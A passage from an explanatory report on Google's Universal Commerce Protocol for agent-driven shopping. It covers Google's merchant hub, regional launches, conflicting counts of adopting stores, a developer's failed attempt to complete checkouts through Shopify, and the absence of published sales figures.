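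Cart transfer has the fewest requirements. It doesn't need a full product feed setup, product warnings or customer service details in Merchant Center. Retailers that choose native checkout must also accept an addendum to Google's terms.

The hub includes a sandbox, a test area where the retailer can send sample requests to its own system and inspect the replies. For example, the retailer might change the delivery address and check that the shipping cost updates. The retailer then publishes its profile, repeats the checks on its live system and waits for Google's support team to review the result.

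For both testing and live sales, the retailer gives Google an API key, and they agree by email on how to send it. They therefore have to deal with each other before the first order.

As before, only retailers that Google selects can join. According to Rijo, Google's pages don't give the number it has admitted.

In June, Google expected to bring the hub to Canada and Australia "in the coming months". Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Merchant Center UCP Integration Hub* that by October Google had moved both launches to 2027. The delay affects the hub for retailers, but not necessarily the checkout for shoppers. Australian retailers were already testing the checkout in June, and reports of its expansion to Canada followed in November. Until the hub arrives, retailers in both countries presumably have to work with Google directly or rely on a company such as Shopify.

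Google's plans don't mention the European Union. Constantin (2026), in *Google launches Universal Cart in the US*, links this to the €890 million fine that the European Commission gave Google in July, €460 million of it for favouring its own services in search results. The link is plausible, because a Google cart inside Google's results could raise the same objection, but Google hasn't given this explanation itself.

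### How many shops have adopted UCP?

Adoption could mean that a shop publishes a profile, responds to agents' requests, lets agents complete purchases, or has made a sale through an agent. Most published figures cover only whether shops publish a profile.

The lowest count of UCP sites is 26. Rijo wrote in September that "just 26 sites have adopted" the protocol, but the figure was already months old. PPC Land had published it by May in *Only 26 sites have implemented UCP*, citing a tracking study by Originality.ai, *UCP (Universal Commerce Protocol), Agentic Commerce Adoption*.

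UCP Checker (2026), another directory, had already listed at least 3,643 verified stores on 13 April, so 26 can't have been the total for the whole web in September. Originality.ai most likely checked a limited list of sites or did its count much earlier.

*The State of Agentic Commerce April 2026* (2026) also reports a figure of 26, but it is an unrelated count of stores in UCP Checker's directory that had not yet moved to the April release. The other 99.4% had, which is consistent with the directory's count of 3,988 stores on the new release, out of about 4,000.

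Even that total was soon too low. According to Lumar's *UCP profile*, Shopify turned UCP on by default for every store in June, and every live profile Lumar found was on Shopify. Shopify has millions of merchants, so there could now be millions of profiles. But most of them would exist because of one decision by Shopify, and some shop owners may not know they have a profile.

A count of profiles can also miss retailers that sell through UCP. Lumar found no profile at Target, Walmart, Wayfair, Etsy or Nike. Yet Google named all but Etsy when it launched Universal Cart, and Etsy was one of the first two retailers in Google's checkout. These retailers may show their profiles only to platforms they know, or keep them at another address, since Google asks each retailer to enter its profile's location.

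One profile can also cover several shops. storekit, which runs online ordering for restaurants, can list up to 25 venues in a single profile. storekit isn't Shopify, so Lumar's search evidently missed some profiles.

### From a working request to a completed purchase

storekit's profiles also show how little a profile can promise. In storekit's *UCP Discovery*, the sample lists only the cart capability, and the section for payment handlers is empty on purpose. An agent can put lunch in the basket, but the customer has to pay on the restaurant's own page. A survey that counted profiles would treat this restaurant the same as one where the agent could place the order.

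With other shops, an agent can't tell from the profile at all. The company CartAI built a connection to live Shopify stores and described its progress in the forum thread *Seeking guidance on `complete_checkout` for agentic commerce platform*. Product search, carts and checkout sessions worked, and the session reached `ready_for_complete` with the buyer's details, delivery, totals and payment handlers in place.

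Another post in the thread solved the earlier problem with the missing IP address by naming the right header, `Shopify-Buyer-IP`. Shopify's system then accepted the format of the request but still refused to place the order:

| Field | Reply |
|---|---|
| Status | `requires_escalation` |
| Code | `checkout_completion_ineligible` |
| Severity | `requires_buyer_review` |
| Instruction | Use the `continue_url` to finish on the retailer's storefront |

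CartAI compared the profiles of several shops, and their capabilities looked identical. It asked whether the decision depended on a setting at the shop, Shopify's trust in the platform, or something missing from CartAI's own profile. It also asked whether an agent could find out before trying to pay. When no one answered, it posted the question again. By June, Shopify had not explained the refusal in the thread.

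The request that CartAI posted may offer a clue, because it gave the address of a sample profile that Shopify publishes for testing rather than a profile of CartAI's own. Shopify might reasonably refuse to take payment from a platform that identifies itself this way. But CartAI may have changed this later, and Shopify's documentation also describes agents that hand the shopper over to the storefront as a normal arrangement.

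Whatever the cause, the refusal followed UCP's rules. The reply included a status, a severity and a link, so a well-built agent could still help the shopper finish the purchase. But the shopper had already chosen the product, given an address and picked a delivery option before the agent learned that it couldn't place the order. A platform that wanted to promise "buy it here" would have to know sooner whether its agent could do so.

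No public survey seems to have tested how many shops let an agent place an order. Such a test would have to go as far as sending the Complete request, which would place a real order at every shop that accepted it.

### Sales

As of early December 2026, neither Google, Shopify nor any retailer appears to have published the number or value of orders placed through UCP, or a conversion rate. There are also no holiday results for Universal Cart, which launched about six weeks before Black Friday.

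The closest available figures don't measure UCP use. In January, Shopify reported 14-fold growth in orders, but this covered all AI agents and came before Google's UCP checkout was live. PPC Land cites about $67 billion in sales that "AI and agents" drove during Cyber Week 2025, but UCP launched about six weeks later. Walmart's poor conversion rate was for ChatGPT's Instant Checkout, which had a different design and different customers.

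Retailers in Google's programme could fill part of this gap. Their Merchant Center reports include clicks on "Buy now" and completed purchases, so each can calculate its own conversion rate on Google. To find out whether UCP brings in extra sales, they would also need to know how many of those customers would otherwise have bought on the retailer's own site. The best way to measure that would be to offer the button to a random half of shoppers and compare each retailer's total sales to the two groups. Google would have to run the experiment because it controls who sees the button.
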